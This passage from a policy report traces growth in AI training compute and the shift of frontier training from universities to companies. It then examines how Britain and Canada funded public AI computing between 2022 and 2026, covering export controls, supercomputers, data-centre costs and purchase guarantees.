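| GPT-4 | 2023 | United States | 2 × 10^25 | 1,900 years |
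| Grok 4 | 2025 | United States | 5 × 10^26 | 49,000 years |

The last column is only for comparing sizes, because a model like GPT-3 would not fit in one chip's memory during training. The AlexNet and AlphaGo Zero figures follow from OpenAI's analysis. Epoch AI estimates GPT-4's compute, and its research summary lists Grok 4's training run, by Elon Musk's company xAI, as the largest known.

Training GPT-3 took about 630,000 times as much compute as training AlexNet, and training Grok 4 took a billion times as much as AlexNet. An H100 is roughly 600 times as fast as the graphics cards that trained AlexNet, so the remaining factor of about 1.6 million for Grok 4 could come only from running more chips for longer. Anyone who could buy one chip could benefit from the faster hardware, but very few organisations could pay for the extra chips and running time. By the time of GPT-4, a single training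 run cost tens of millions of dollars.

### Universities fall behind companies

Canada and Britain had put most of their AI money into universities, the institutions least able to keep up with this growth. *The De-democratization of AI* (Ahmed and Wahed, 2020) examines 171,394 papers from 57 leading computer science conferences between 2000 and 2019 to estimate the effect of deep learning. It treats AlexNet's victory in 2012 as a shock that affected AI research but largely spared the rest of computer science. It compares each of ten AI conferences with a weighted combination of 47 conferences in other fields, chosen to match the AI conference closely before 2012, and uses the difference after 2012 as the estimate.

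The 46 technology companies in the Fortune Global 500 published about 44 more papers per AI conference each year than the comparison predicted, and the world's 50 top-ranked universities published about 40 more. Universities ranked 201 to 300 together published 14 fewer than predicted, and those ranked 301 to 500 published about six fewer. The effect disappeared when Ahmed and Wahed reran the analysis as if the shock had happened in 2009, or in software engineering. The size of the losses depended on how they counted papers. When they divided each paper among its authors' institutions, universities ranked 51 to 200 also lost ground.

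The companies were working with universities, not simply replacing them. They wrote about 41 more papers per conference each year with universities, mainly those in the top 50, and only eight more alone. The companies needed the best universities' deep learning experts, who in turn needed the companies' chips and data.

This is good evidence that research became more concentrated after 2012, but weaker evidence that compute was the reason. Deep learning also made large private datasets and scarce specialists more valuable, and companies were hiring professors throughout the period. Ahmed and Wahed supported the compute explanation by showing that company papers used more deep learning vocabulary, but this doesn't distinguish the effect of compute from the effects of data and specialists. Some researchers may also have moved into AI from the comparison fields, which would exaggerate the gap.

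Besiroglu and colleagues measured compute more directly, using 650 notable models. They called a model large-scale if its training compute was in the top quarter for its time. Academic laboratories built about 65 percent of large-scale models in the early 2010s and about 10 percent in the early 2020s. Industry-only teams built 81 percent in 2022. Academic institutions working alone built one of the 23 models with more than a billion parameters that appeared that year.

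The gap was narrower in everyday research. Among 2,333 papers at the 2021 NeurIPS conference, teams with industry members reported hardware that was, on average, five times as powerful as other teams' hardware. Some industry teams had no better equipment than academics, but about 30 percent had better equipment than any academic group. Universities adapted by studying models that companies had trained and released. Sixty-five papers at the conference examined Google's language model BERT or models related to it.

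Besides money, a large cluster needs specialists in distributed computing and engineers who can deal with hardware failures in the middle of a run. A group of one professor and a few doctoral students rarely includes either. Many academics also prefer questions that need little compute. A government that gave its universities chips would therefore have solved only part of the problem.

China was a partial exception. A notable fraction of the large models from outside industry came from Chinese research organisations. According to Besiroglu and colleagues, state-sponsored laboratories such as the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence received unrivalled compute and funding. The divide between universities and companies therefore depended partly on policy. By 2025, however, industry dominated worldwide. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* credits companies with 87 of 2025's 95 notable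 models and academia with one.

### Training compute by country

Once companies had taken over large-scale training, a country's share of it depended on which companies had their headquarters there. Poleg's *Where frontier AI compute is concentrated* adds up the estimated training compute of the models in Epoch AI's database for each year, dividing joint projects equally among the countries involved. In data to August 2026, the United States and China account for nearly all of this compute. This is a large change from the 2010s, when landmark models also came from Toronto and London.

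Counting models gives a less extreme result. According to Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models*, the United States has developed over half of known models trained with more than 10^23 operations and China a quarter, while the European Union has developed 45 and Britain 41. Epoch AI's chart data, which treat international projects as a separate group, put China's share nearer 37 percent, so the split between the two leaders is uncertain on this measure. The number of these models grew from one in late 2019 to about 450 by September 2025.

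Counting Britain's 41 models gives one that barely passes the threshold the same weight as one trained with 5,000 times as much compute. If all 41 had used exactly 10^23 operations, their combined compute would have been less than 1 percent of Grok 4's. Many used more, so the true total is higher, but the example shows how a country can keep producing large models while its share of training compute falls almost to nothing.

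Britain's position also depends on whether analysts count DeepMind's models as British or American. Stanford HAI credits the United States with 50 notable models in 2025, China with 30, South Korea with five, and Britain, Canada and France with one each. Google, DeepMind's owner, released 12, so its London researchers evidently added little to the British total. Counting models by where their researchers work would raise Britain's total considerably and Canada's by less.

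All these figures are based on estimates, because the leading American developers no longer publish their training compute. Epoch AI infers it from hardware, model details or test results, and Poleg's totals exclude models without an estimate. This probably understates the American share, because some of the most secretive developers are also among the largest.

### What a scaling law does not settle

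A scaling law shows that more compute improves performance when the method stays the same. It does not show that researchers matter less, because neither OpenAI nor DeepMind varied the quality of the researchers. The transformer took very little compute to develop. By OpenAI's estimate, the published result used about 16 times as much compute as AlexNet, and GPT-3 later used about 40,000 times as much as the transformer. A good university group could have afforded the transformer experiment, which made GPT-3 possible.

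The small exponent in the compute formula can even be an argument for hiring researchers. If ten times the compute lowers loss by only 11 percent, a new method that lowers it by 11 percent is worth ten times the compute, and one that lowers it by 5 percent is worth nearly three times. Chinchilla was an improvement of this kind, since DeepMind got a much better model from the same amount of compute it had used for Gopher.

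The argument that national power shifted also assumes that ideas spread between countries more easily than chips do. Suppose one country has 100 units of compute and another has 10, and researchers in the smaller country find a method that doubles what each unit can do. If they publish it, the two countries have the equivalent of 200 and 20 units, still a ratio of ten to one. If they keep it secret, the ratio falls to five to one. DeepMind published the Chinchilla rule, so the companies with the largest budgets, nearly all of them outside Britain, gained the most from it.

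The premise held for most of the period to 2022, because researchers published their best methods and Google, OpenAI and universities built on one another's work. It has weakened as the leading developers have stopped disclosing how they train their models. This secrecy makes researchers more valuable to the country whose companies employ them, but it does little for a country whose researchers work for foreign companies.

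Diminishing returns also limit how far a smaller country falls behind. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) estimates that training compute for frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020. At that rate, a developer limited to a tenth of the leader's compute can carry out a training run of any given size about 17 months after the leader. With a thousandth, the delay is more than four years. China in the 2020s resembled the first case, and a country relying on university clusters was nearer the second.

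The scaling laws therefore support the claim that compute became the limiting input for anyone building a frontier model, but they are not evidence that talent lost its value. The claim that the ranking of countries in AI changed also depends on evidence about who could pay for chips and how freely methods spread.

### Reinforcement learning and longer reasoning

The scaling laws of 2020 and 2022 describe pre-training, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. Developers then adjust the model to make it useful, a stage called post-training. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) estimates that, until 2024, most language models used about 100 times as much compute for pre-training as for post-training.

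In September 2024 OpenAI released the first reasoning models, which write out a long chain of intermediate steps before they answer. Developers train them with reinforcement learning. The model attempts problems in fields such as mathematics or programming, a program checks the results, and training strengthens the kinds of reasoning that led to correct answers. Epoch AI roughly estimates that these methods let a developer reach the same performance with a tenth of the pre-training compute. Post-training had used so little compute that increasing it several times over added little to the cost.

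Each generation of GPT had used about 100 times as much training compute as the one before. In February 2025, OpenAI released GPT-4.5, a very large model that many people found disappointing, according to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* GPT-5 followed that August and was better than GPT-4.5 at many tasks, though OpenAI had probably trained it with less compute.

This weakened the link between the size of the final training run and the quality of the model, but developers still needed compute. OpenAI probably used more in total to develop GPT-5 than GPT-4.5, because finding good reinforcement-learning methods takes many experiments. Lee (2025), in *Today’s largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*, calculated that the largest site could complete this many runs in a month. A company with that capacity can repeatedly test ideas at a scale that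 few other laboratories can match even once. Epoch AI also expected that post-training would yield large gains from little compute for only slightly more than a year, since developers were increasing it about tenfold every four months and it would soon rival pre-training in size.

Epoch AI combines many tests into one capability score. The best score rose by 14 points a year after reasoning models appeared, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning.

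Longer reasoning also requires more compute each time someone uses a model. Producing one token takes about two operations per parameter, so a 500-token answer from a model with 100 billion parameters takes about 10^14 operations. If the model first writes 20,000 tokens of reasoning, the same answer takes about 41 times as many operations. In 2020 a country could have treated compute as something its developers needed for a few months at a time to train a model. With reasoning models, its companies and public services need a lot of compute whenever they ask one a hard question, even if someone else trained it.

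## Britain and Canada count their chips, 2022 to 2026

Between 2022 and 2025 the US government began to ration AI chips by country, starting with China. From October 2022, companies needed an American licence to sell China the fastest AI chips or American equipment for making advanced chips, and they could expect a refusal. The Commerce Department set limits on a chip's speed and on how quickly it exchanges data with other chips, which matters because a large training run needs thousands of chips to work as one machine. Nvidia's A100 and H100 exceeded both limits. Nvidia then sold China versions with slower connections, and in October 2023 the department changed the test to block those too.

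The Biden administration published the AI Diffusion Rule in January 2025, in its last full week in office. The rule sorted all countries into three tiers.

| Tier | Examples | Limit on advanced AI chips |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 18 close allies | Britain, Canada, Germany, Japan | None |
| Most other countries | India, Israel, Poland, Switzerland | About 50,000 H100s per country through 2027, with more for approved companies |
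| Countries under a US arms embargo | China, Iran, Russia | Almost none |

The rule limited middle-tier countries' chip imports by total computing power. A chip's score was its speed, in trillions of operations a second, times the number of bits in each number it handled. An H100 performs about 990 trillion 16-bit operations a second, so its score was about 15,800. Each country could import chips with a total score of 790 million, or about 50,000 H100s. The Trump administration withdrew the rule in May 2025, two days before companies had to start complying with most of it.

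The tiers ranked countries by how much the US government trusted them. A high rank allowed a country to buy chips but didn't provide the money for them. Britain could have imported any number under the rule, but its fastest public AI computer had about 5,500 Nvidia chips when it opened in July 2025. That was a ninth of the number the rule would have let Poland's companies and public bodies import in total.

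### Third in the world, with 1.3 percent of the computing

The British government asked a panel led by Zoubin Ghahramani, a Cambridge professor and a vice president of research at Google, to review the country's computing needs. The UK Government's *Independent Review of The Future of Compute* (2023), published that March, reported that Britain ranked third in the world for investment and innovation in AI, yet had only 1.3 percent of global computing capacity in November 2022 and no machine among the 25 fastest. In 2005 only the United States had more computing power than Britain and Japan, but by 2022 Britain had fallen to tenth. Its best public machine, ARCHER2 in Edinburgh, ranked 28th, and the fastest American machine, Frontier, was 56 times as powerful.

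The 1.3 percent figure describes general supercomputers, not AI chips, but the trade publication DIGIT repeated it and concluded that Britain was clearly falling behind. The figure comes from the Top500, a voluntary list that ranks machines by how fast they solve a huge set of equations in 64-bit arithmetic, the precision that weather forecasting and physics often need. AI training mostly uses 16 bits or fewer, which the same chip can handle much faster. The panel lists Leonardo, an Italian machine, at 0.175 exaFLOPS on the Top500 test and 10 exaFLOPS for AI. (An exaFLOPS is 10^18 operations a second.) Technology companies also leave most of their AI data centres off the list, so it misses the largest stocks of AI chips.

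Britain's share of AI compute could therefore have been higher or lower than 1.3 percent. UKTN's *Urgent overhaul of UK AI infrastructure needed, report warns* (2025) gives a later estimate of 3 percent from the Tony Blair Institute, a London think tank. That is a poor result for a country that ranked itself third, but it is close to Britain's share of the world economy and does not suggest a collapse.

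A comparison with Canada gave the panel better evidence for its conclusion. Canada was already paying for hundreds of top-specification graphics chips for each of its three AI institutes, while Britain had no computer dedicated to AI and only a limited number of such chips in its national computers. The panel also cited Sutton's argument for methods that make use of more compute. It recommended an AI Research Resource, a set of AI computers for researchers and companies, by the summer of 2023. It also wanted an exascale machine, one that reaches an exaFLOPS in general scientific work, with a first phase in 2023 and the full system in 2026.

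### Britain cancels and starts again

The Conservative government accepted the main proposals. It funded two AI computers, Dawn at the University of Cambridge and Isambard-AI at the University of Bristol, and in October 2023 it chose Edinburgh for the exascale machine. Labour won the July 2024 election, and in August the new ministers cancelled £800 million for Edinburgh and £500 million for expanding the AI Research Resource, saying that their predecessors had promised the money without budgeting for it. Salmon (2026) recalls in *The AI Research Resource and the UK’s compute needs* that the two parties argued about this for a long time. They disagreed about public finances, and neither claimed that Britain had enough computers. Work on Isambard-AI continued.

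Five months later, in January 2025, the same government reversed course and published the AI Opportunities Action Plan, written by the technology investor Matt Clifford. The OECD's *AI Research Resource (AIRR)* (2026) records the resulting promise of £1 billion to expand the research resource at least twentyfold by 2030. The government revived the Edinburgh machine in June and set out the whole programme in its *UK Compute Roadmap* (2025) in July. The programme would receive up to £2 billion in public money, including over £1 billion for the research resource and up to £750 million for Edinburgh.

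The roadmap's target for the research resource is 420 "AI exaFLOPS" by 2030, up from 21 in 2025. Isambard-AI, in Bristol, supplies nearly all of the 21, so reaching the target would take about 110,000 chips like those it uses. Isambard-AI cost £225 million, and at that price £1 billion would buy only about 93 more AI exaFLOPS. The plan therefore depends on roughly four times as much compute per pound. Newer chips could well provide much of that, and the government also hopes that private partners will share the cost.

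A twentyfold increase in five years means growth of about 82 percent a year. At the pace Emberson estimated, the world's AI computing capacity would grow about 390-fold in the same period. If both happened, the research resource's share of the world's AI compute would fall to a twentieth of its 2025 level. World growth may slow well before 2030, but it would have to fall to about 82 percent a year for Britain's public machines to keep their share.

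In the roadmap, the government said private companies would build the vast majority of Britain's compute. It forecast that the country would need at least 6 GW of data-centre capacity suitable for AI by 2030, three times the capacity then available. It counted £44 billion of private investment in AI data centres over the previous 12 months, 22 times its own commitment to 2030. To attract more, it planned AI Growth Zones, areas where the state would help large projects obtain land, power and permits. Each of the main sites should be able to draw at least 500 MW by 2030, and at least one should be able to draw more than 1 GW. This reliance on private investment was a considerable change from 2023, when Ghahramani's panel concentrated on publicly funded machines for researchers.

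### What Britain was running in late 2026

Isambard-AI fell from 11th to 15th on the Top500 list of the most powerful supercomputers between November 2025 and November 2026, and Dawn fell from 92nd to 117th. Both dropped because other countries and companies had added faster machines.

The first evaluation, by London Economics, a consultancy working for the government, was favourable. It called the speed of the set-up "remarkable" and found that 43 universities had run 414 projects. About two-fifths of users said the machines had led to a new innovation, product or service. A companion report estimated that Britain's AI compute returned £6 for every pound of public spending. Forecasts of this kind are usually high, and most of the benefits they count lie in the future. Ghahramani's panel had collected ratios between 6.5 and 19.5 for earlier British computers.

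Olson (2026), in *Why Did Britain Spend $300 Million on a Single Computer?*, reports that Isambard-AI runs at more than 90 percent of capacity and that applicants to some projects ask for ten times the computing time available. This is weaker evidence of need than it looks, because approved users get access free and people ask for more of anything free. Stronger evidence comes from a May 2026 survey in which 87 percent of users said they could not have done their current work without free access. They had an interest in saying so, but few university groups could have rented hundreds of chips.

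Another consultancy, Technopolis, estimated for the government that British users need 33 billion to 40 billion hours of H100 time a year and will need 1.1 trillion by 2031. The current need is equivalent to about four million H100s running nonstop all year. They would draw around 6 GW, about three times the data-centre capacity that the roadmap had counted in the country a year earlier. Either British users get most of their compute from abroad or the estimate is too high.

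Salmon also reports Technopolis's finding that national facilities meet about 15 percent of demand. Isambard-AI's chips can supply at most 48 million hours a year, little more than a thousandth of the estimated total, so the 15 percent must measure something else, perhaps how survey respondents divided their use. Technopolis acknowledged that its survey probably over-represented people who already used the national machines. The London Economics report, a safer guide, found that capacity was sufficient at first, but that demand began to strain it once a government venture fund, Sovereign AI, started giving computing time to start-ups.

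The Edinburgh machine had not yet been ordered. EPCC (2026), the university centre that will run it, launched the procurement at the end of July 2026, expects to name the winner in early 2027 and plans to open the service in the first quarter of 2028. Ghahramani's panel had wanted the full system in 2026, and the date in the roadmap was 2027. EPCC is increasing the power capacity of a computer room from 6 MW to 30 MW to house the machine. In September the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, signed the beam that completed the building's frame, according to EPCC's *AI Minister marks milestone on supercomputer build* (2026).

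Meanwhile the national research funding agency decided to close ARCHER2 more than a year before its replacement arrives, which will leave Britain without a national general-purpose supercomputer for all of 2027. In 2023 Britain had worried that its best general machine ranked only 28th. Mark Parsons, EPCC's director, called the decision inexplicable, though he saw one benefit in the long delay, because scientists have had time to adapt much of their software to graphics chips.

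### Canada pledges billions

Canada had a small head start in AI computers for researchers. In April 2024 its government committed C$2 billion over five years to compute alone, 16 times the budget of its entire original 2017 AI strategy. The OECD's *Canadian Sovereign AI Compute Strategy* (2026) divides the programme into support for private data centres, public supercomputers, and a fund to help companies pay for computing time.

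In December 2024 Justin Trudeau's government promised a larger sum, C$15 billion in loans and equity, for data centres that Canadian pension funds would also back. It hoped to generate C$45 billion in projects, but The Logic reported that the scheme never launched. Mark Carney's first budget, in November 2025, did not revive the scheme or give the AI minister, Evan Solomon, new capital for deals with data-centre developers. It did include C$925.6 million for public AI infrastructure, according to Unpublished's *Carney's budget reveals $925.6 million plan to support 'sovereign public AI infrastructure'*.

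Solomon's department then looked for builders. The Government of Canada's *Enabling large-scale sovereign AI data centres* invited proposals from companies between January and February 2026. A second call, in April, offered C$890 million for an organisation to build a public AI supercomputer (Hemmadi, 2026, *Canada needs a builder for one of the world’s most powerful supercomputers*). In May the department announced progress on a project with the telecoms company TELUS, whose chief executive, Darren Entwistle, said its first AI data centre, in Rimouski, Quebec, had sold out.

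The Government of Canada's new national strategy, "AI for All", followed in June. *Canada’s National Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (2026) describes the country's research as world-class and its sovereign compute as "nascent", particularly in cloud services, and promises a world-leading supercomputer by 2031. Much of the older way of ranking countries survives in the document. It lists Hinton, Bengio and Sutton, the university programmes, and a Canadian company that builds frontier models, and concludes that Canada leads the world by "the measure that matters most for long-term competitiveness". A few lines later, it lists reliance on foreign computing providers among the weaknesses Canada cannot leave unaddressed.

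### How a purchase guarantee works

In its November 2026 budget, Ottawa promised to help Canadian AI companies obtain 500 MW of sovereign compute. BetaKit's *Canadian tech sees promise in federal government’s 500-MW sovereign AI compute pledge* (2026) reported that the consultancy BCG had estimated the country's AI data-centre capacity at about 300 MW, enough for roughly 210,000 H100s. That estimate includes capacity that foreign companies use, whereas the 500 MW is for Canadian companies. Ottawa proposed "backstops and offtake agreements", which it had already used for mining and carbon-capture projects, and did not offer to build any of the capacity itself.

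An offtake agreement is a contract to buy a set amount of something before anyone has produced it, and a backstop is a promise to pay only if other buyers do not. Both address a problem with how data centres are financed. A developer borrows heavily to build a data centre and repays the loan from years of rent, so the lender wants long contracts with customers who will certainly still be there. A start-up with enough cash for 18 months cannot sign such a contract, even if it would pay a higher price, so the developer sells to a large foreign technology company that can. The start-up is then left without the compute it needs to grow into a customer the lender would accept. Sean Mullin, a former economic adviser to the prime minister who helped design the C$2 billion programme, described this to BetaKit as a chicken-and-egg problem.

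Suppose a developer plans a 100 MW site, and ten start-ups want 10 MW each. Each start-up has a 20 percent chance of failing before the loan is repaid. If the lender depended on a single start-up, it would have a 20 percent chance of losing all the rent. With ten, the expected loss is still 20 percent of the rent, but the chance of losing half or more is only about 3 percent. If the government then promises to pay for any space the start-ups leave empty, the lender bears almost no risk from their failure and can lend as if to the government. The expected public cost is the rent on 20 MW, or less if the developer finds new tenants.

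The 3 percent holds only if the start-ups fail independently of one another. A collapse in AI investment could cause most of them to fail at once, when nobody else wanted the space, and the government would owe rent on the whole site. A guarantee looks cheap in the budget when the government announces it because its largest costs arise only in a bad year.

It is also uncertain how much guarantees would add to capacity. Ali Asaria, who runs the start-up Transformer Lab, told BetaKit that "almost nobody has capacity available at any price". If developers can already sell everything they build, as TELUS did in Rimouski, a guarantee mostly changes which customers get it. That may be worth paying for, since the purpose is to help Canadian start-ups, but it would not raise Canada's total stock of chips in the short run. A guarantee adds capacity only where a lender would otherwise have refused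 a loan. Bell, the telecoms company, plans a 1.2 GW site in Saskatchewan, more than twice the government's target. Mullin thought 500 MW was a lot for 2026 but might be only a small share of demand by 2028 or 2029.

Britain has made a similar promise to a different kind of company. EconoTimes' *U.K. Awards £146.8 Million AI Hardware Contracts to Three Firms* (2026) reported in December that Fractile, OLIX and Lumai, which develop AI hardware, would supply systems for the AI Research Resource. A new chip company struggles to win its first customer because no one has used its product at scale, and the government agreed to be that customer. Britain is taking more risk than Ottawa would with data-centre space, because another tenant can rent the space but few others will want a new chip that disappoints.

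### Who counts as Canadian

On 26 November 2026 Solomon announced new terms for the fund that helps companies pay for compute. The fund started in March 2025 with C$300 million and now has C$1 billion. According to BetaKit's *Feds will now pay 80 percent of costs* (2026), the fund will pay up to 80 percent of a company's eligible costs if the compute provider is Canadian-owned and up to 50 percent otherwise. Applicants must have fewer than 500 employees and compute costs between C$100,000 and C$5 million.

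The most important part of the announcement is its definition of a sovereign provider, which must be incorporated, owned and operated in Canada, have the authority to make decisions there, and keep and process data in the country. McIntyre (2026) explains in *Ottawa just gave its clearest definition yet of sovereign AI* that in the first phase, Canadian subsidiaries of foreign companies qualified for the same 67 percent subsidy as Canadian-owned providers, provided that the computers and data stayed in Canada. In 20 months, Ottawa had added Canadian control to a definition of sovereign compute that had been based on location.

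After the subsidy, a start-up with a C$1 million bill pays C$500,000 if it rents from an American company's Canadian subsidiary and C$200,000 if it rents from a Canadian-owned provider. The Canadian-owned provider could charge two and a half times as much and the start-up would pay no more. This should help Canadian-owned providers win business, but they may also capture some of the subsidy by raising prices, especially while capacity is scarce. Those that use Nvidia chips are still exposed to American export policy.

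The fund has been slow so far, and its awards have been small. It has committed just over C$118 million to 89 companies, or about C$1.3 million each. If an H100 rents for C$4 an hour, that pays for 38 chips for a year. This is enough for a company to adapt an existing model and serve customers, but not to train a frontier model.

### What each government changed its mind about

Britain changed its policy on public spending on compute three times in just over two years. The government accepted the case for spending in 2023, cancelled most of the money in August 2024 because of the budget, and restored it between January and July 2025. Over the same period, ministers came to expect private companies to own nearly all of the country's AI compute. In June 2026 they extended the policy to chips. ServerNews' *Великобритания потратит $1 млрд на ИИ-суперкомпьютер с британскими чипами* (2026) reported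 a plan to spend about $1 billion on an AI supercomputer with some British chips.

Canada accepted the need for compute later, in 2024, and has not reversed that position. Its policy changes since then have been about who should pay for the machines and who should own them. It dropped large state loans for data centres in 2025 and turned to guarantees in 2026. That November, it stopped treating foreign subsidiaries as equal to Canadian companies.

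| | Britain | Canada |
| --- | --- | --- |
| First large commitment to AI compute | 2023 | 2024 |
| Plan that failed or stopped | £1.3 billion, cancelled in 2024 and mostly restored in 2025 | C$15 billion financing scheme, never launched |
| Next large public supercomputer | Early 2028 | By 2031 |
| Data-centre capacity | About 2 GW in 2025, much of it unsuited to AI | About 300 MW for AI in 2026 |
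| Capacity goal | At least 6 GW for AI by 2030 | 500 MW for Canadian AI companies, no fixed date |

Britain and Canada have swapped positions in public AI computing since 2023. Ghahramani's panel cited Canada as an example because its AI institutes had their own chips and British researchers did not. By late 2026, British researchers had been using one of the world's fastest AI computers for over a year, while Canada had only begun looking for an organisation to build one that April. Britain's cancellation did less harm than it might have because Isambard-AI was already under way and the University of Bristol built it unusually fast.

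Neither government gave up on research talent. In June 2026 Britain awarded £60 million to AI laboratories at Oxford and University College London. *Oxford and UCL labs receive £60m AI funding boost* (Saran, 2026) presents this as an admission that Britain cannot compete with the largest technology companies on cash and compute. If that is the reasoning, the government is now paying researchers partly because chips have become too expensive, whereas in 2018 it did so because researchers seemed to be all that mattered.

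### The case for adoption over compute

Some analysts think both countries are buying the wrong thing. Like Brookings, they recommend adapting models that others have built. In their view, a country gains from AI when its firms and public services use it, much as it gains from electricity without making turbines.

The Canadian government's figures support them. Only 12 percent of Canadian businesses used AI to produce goods or services in the year to mid-2025. Among small and medium-sized firms the share was about 8 percent, compared with 18 percent in France, 26 percent in Germany and 29 to 42 percent in the leading Nordic countries. Canada ranked 44th of 47 countries for AI training and literacy and 42nd for trust in AI. The June strategy identifies low literacy and low trust as the "binding constraints" on wider use, and does not list a shortage of chips among them. Ottawa's guarantee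 of the rent on a data centre will not lead a firm to adopt AI if the firm does not know what to do with it. The strategy aims to raise business adoption to 60 percent by 2034.

Cost strengthens this argument. A country that wants to stay near the front has to keep buying, because public machines fall down the rankings quickly. Dawn fell 25 places in a year. Britain can't buy enough chips to reach the front anyway. Anthropic alone has access to more than 220,000 Nvidia chips at one site in Tennessee, 40 times as many as Isambard-AI has and twice the number equivalent to Britain's target for 2030. Many companies also don't need a frontier model. In a Capgemini survey that Olson cites, 58 percent of about 260 executives at large companies planned to use more small, specialised models within a year.

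The best reply is that the supply of models can be interrupted, as it was in June 2026, when an American order led Anthropic to suspend two of them. A country whose banks and hospitals depend on such models would lose more from another order than one that never adopted them, so successful adoption strengthens the case for some domestic compute. This does not mean the compute must be at the frontier. Simon McIntosh-Smith, who runs the Bristol centre, told Olson that Isambard-AI can still produce something "good enough", and he is probably right for a bank that wants to summarise its internal reports.

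Wider adoption also requires more computing power. If adoption in Canada reached 60 percent and each firm used as much AI as adopters do now, businesses would need about five times as much inference. They could rent it at home, where little capacity is available, or abroad, which is cheaper for the taxpayer but exposes them to decisions made in Washington. The two policies are therefore less opposed than they seem. The Canadian access fund already serves both, since it pays the computing bills of small firms with products to sell.

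The supercomputers are harder to justify on these grounds, because they mainly serve researchers. About three-quarters of Isambard-AI's time goes to academic work, such as training AI to help design personalised cancer vaccines. The rest goes to companies, including the start-up Cosine, which is training a language model, partly on British data, that banks, telecoms companies and arms manufacturers can run on their own servers as a fallback if an American supplier cuts them off. Cosine plans to offer the model in early 2027, and those customers will have to decide whether it is worth paying for, since they can download a Chinese model for free.

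## Capital requirements outgrow public budgets, 2023 to 2026

Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*. At that rate, it would spend the equivalent of Britain's £2 billion programme for public AI computing, which runs until 2030, in less than four weeks. In 2023, it spent $433 million on computing in the entire year, which a medium-sized government could have matched.

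### What a training run costs

*The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024) estimated training costs for 41 models released between late 2015 and the end of 2023, each among the ten largest by training compute when it came out. Its preferred method adds the cost of electricity to the value the chips lose during the run, rather than to their full price, because the developer still has the chips afterwards. Chips lose about 28 percent of their value in the first year, mainly because better ones keep appearing.

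Suppose a developer pays $300 million for 10,000 chips with their servers and network, and trains a model on them for 100 days. The hardware loses about 9 percent of its value during the run, so the run costs about $26 million plus electricity. The developer benefits from the other 91 percent only if it has more models to train or customers to serve. By the same method, training GPT-4 cost about $40 million, on hardware that cost about $800 million to buy. A company with a cloud business can therefore train a model for a small fraction of what a newcomer has to raise to buy the hardware. The newcomer could rent instead, but Cottier and colleagues' cost estimates were about twice as high on average when they used cloud rental prices.

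Training costs grew by a factor of 2.4 a year from 2016, with a plausible range of 2.0 to 2.9. At that rate, costs rise about 80-fold in five years. Chips gave about 38 percent more computing per dollar each year, but developers increased the computing used for their largest models much faster.

Cottier and colleagues added the cost of experiments and research staff to their estimates for four models, including GPT-3 and GPT-4. Hardware made up 47 to 64 percent of the total, staff 29 to 49 percent and energy 2 to 6 percent. The staff share is larger than a shift from talent to chips might suggest. It hardly changed between GPT-3 and GPT-4, while hardware costs rose from $4 million to $90 million and the number of credited contributors from 25 to 284. The staff share is also the roughest estimate, because Cottier and colleagues had to guess what share of their time contributors spent on each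 model, and assumed anything from 5 to 80 percent for most of them.

If the trend in training costs continues, the largest run will cost about $1 billion by the start of 2027. The leading developers keep the costs of individual runs private, so outsiders can't check this projection, but more is known about total spending. OpenAI committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026, according to Epoch AI. A $1 billion run would be about a fortieth of Anthropic's current annual spending on compute. The rest goes to experiments, other models and inference.

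Staff have probably become a smaller share of costs. Awesome Capital (2026), a blog, reproduces an Epoch AI estimate that Anthropic spent $9.7 billion in 2025, including $6.8 billion on compute. That leaves at most 30 percent for staff. The comparison with GPT-4 isn't exact, because Anthropic's figure includes the cost of serving customers.

### Companies outspend even the American government

*Trends in AI Supercomputers* covers about 500 systems from 2019 to early 2025, each of which, when it began operating, had at least 1 percent of the performance of the leading system at the time. The performance of the leading systems grew by a factor of 2.5 a year, about half from adding chips and half from better chips. Their hardware cost grew by a factor of 1.9 a year, more slowly than training costs, partly because developers trained for longer on the same machine.

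In 2019 the leading AI supercomputer was Summit, at an American government laboratory, and its hardware cost about $200 million. By March 2025 it was xAI's Colossus, whose hardware cost about $7 billion. The two most expensive government systems, both American, cost about $600 million each. Even in the United States, which leads the world in AI compute, the government had fallen far behind companies, so Britain and Canada could hardly have expected to keep up with public money.

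Companies' share of the computing power in the dataset rose from about 40 percent in 2019 to 80 percent in 2025, while the share held by governments and universities fell from about 60 percent to 15 percent. The dataset covers only 10 to 20 percent of the world's AI supercomputer capacity. Public machines are better represented than private ones because governments announce theirs, so the real shift was probably larger. A large technology company builds dozens of machines because it can sell what they produce, while a government typically buys a few for research.

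The $200 billion that the paper projects for the leading machine of 2030 covers only hardware, and the building would add about $90 billion. On the same trend, the leading machine would cost $25 billion in mid-2027. These figures are extrapolated from cost estimates that could be wrong by a factor of three, and the trend can continue only if AI earns enough to pay for it.

### The price of a gigawatt

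Epoch AI's model estimates that a typical American site with 1 GW of power for its computing equipment costs $38 billion to build and $0.9 billion a year to run. To compare the two, the model converts the upfront cost into a yearly charge that covers depreciation and a return for investors. Each dollar spent on servers and networking adds 24 cents to this charge, and each dollar spent on buildings adds 13 cents, because buildings last longer. These rates and the totals imply roughly the following split.

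| | Up front | Per year |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Servers (including chips) and networking | $24 billion | $5.8 billion |
| Building, power equipment, cooling and other works | $14 billion | $1.8 billion |
| Electricity, staff, maintenance and taxes | – | $0.9 billion |
| Total | $38 billion | $8.5 billion |

Electricity accounts for about $0.6 billion of the yearly total, and the equipment that supplies it costs more. *How much does a GW of data center capacity actually cost* cites estimates from the research firm Bernstein that generators and turbines make up 6 percent of the cost of building a site, transformers 5 percent and backup power supplies 4 percent. Together these come to nearly $6 billion on a $38 billion site. Another estimate from Epoch AI is higher, at $44 billion per gigawatt, entirely because of the computing hardware.

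The site's yearly cost depends on how long the hardware stays useful. It would be about $13 billion if the hardware lasted three years and about $7 billion if it lasted seven. Google writes off its servers over six years, but nobody yet knows whether chips bought in 2026 will be worth running in 2032.

One such site would cost $8.5 billion (about £6.4 billion) a year, nearly a third of Britain's public research budget. Britain could afford that by cutting other spending, but it would have only one site, which would need new servers within a few years. The government's roadmap calls for about 4 GW of additional AI capacity by 2030, which would cost around $150 billion at this price. The £44 billion of private investment that ministers counted in 2025 would pay for about 1.5 GW.

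### Public budgets beside company spending

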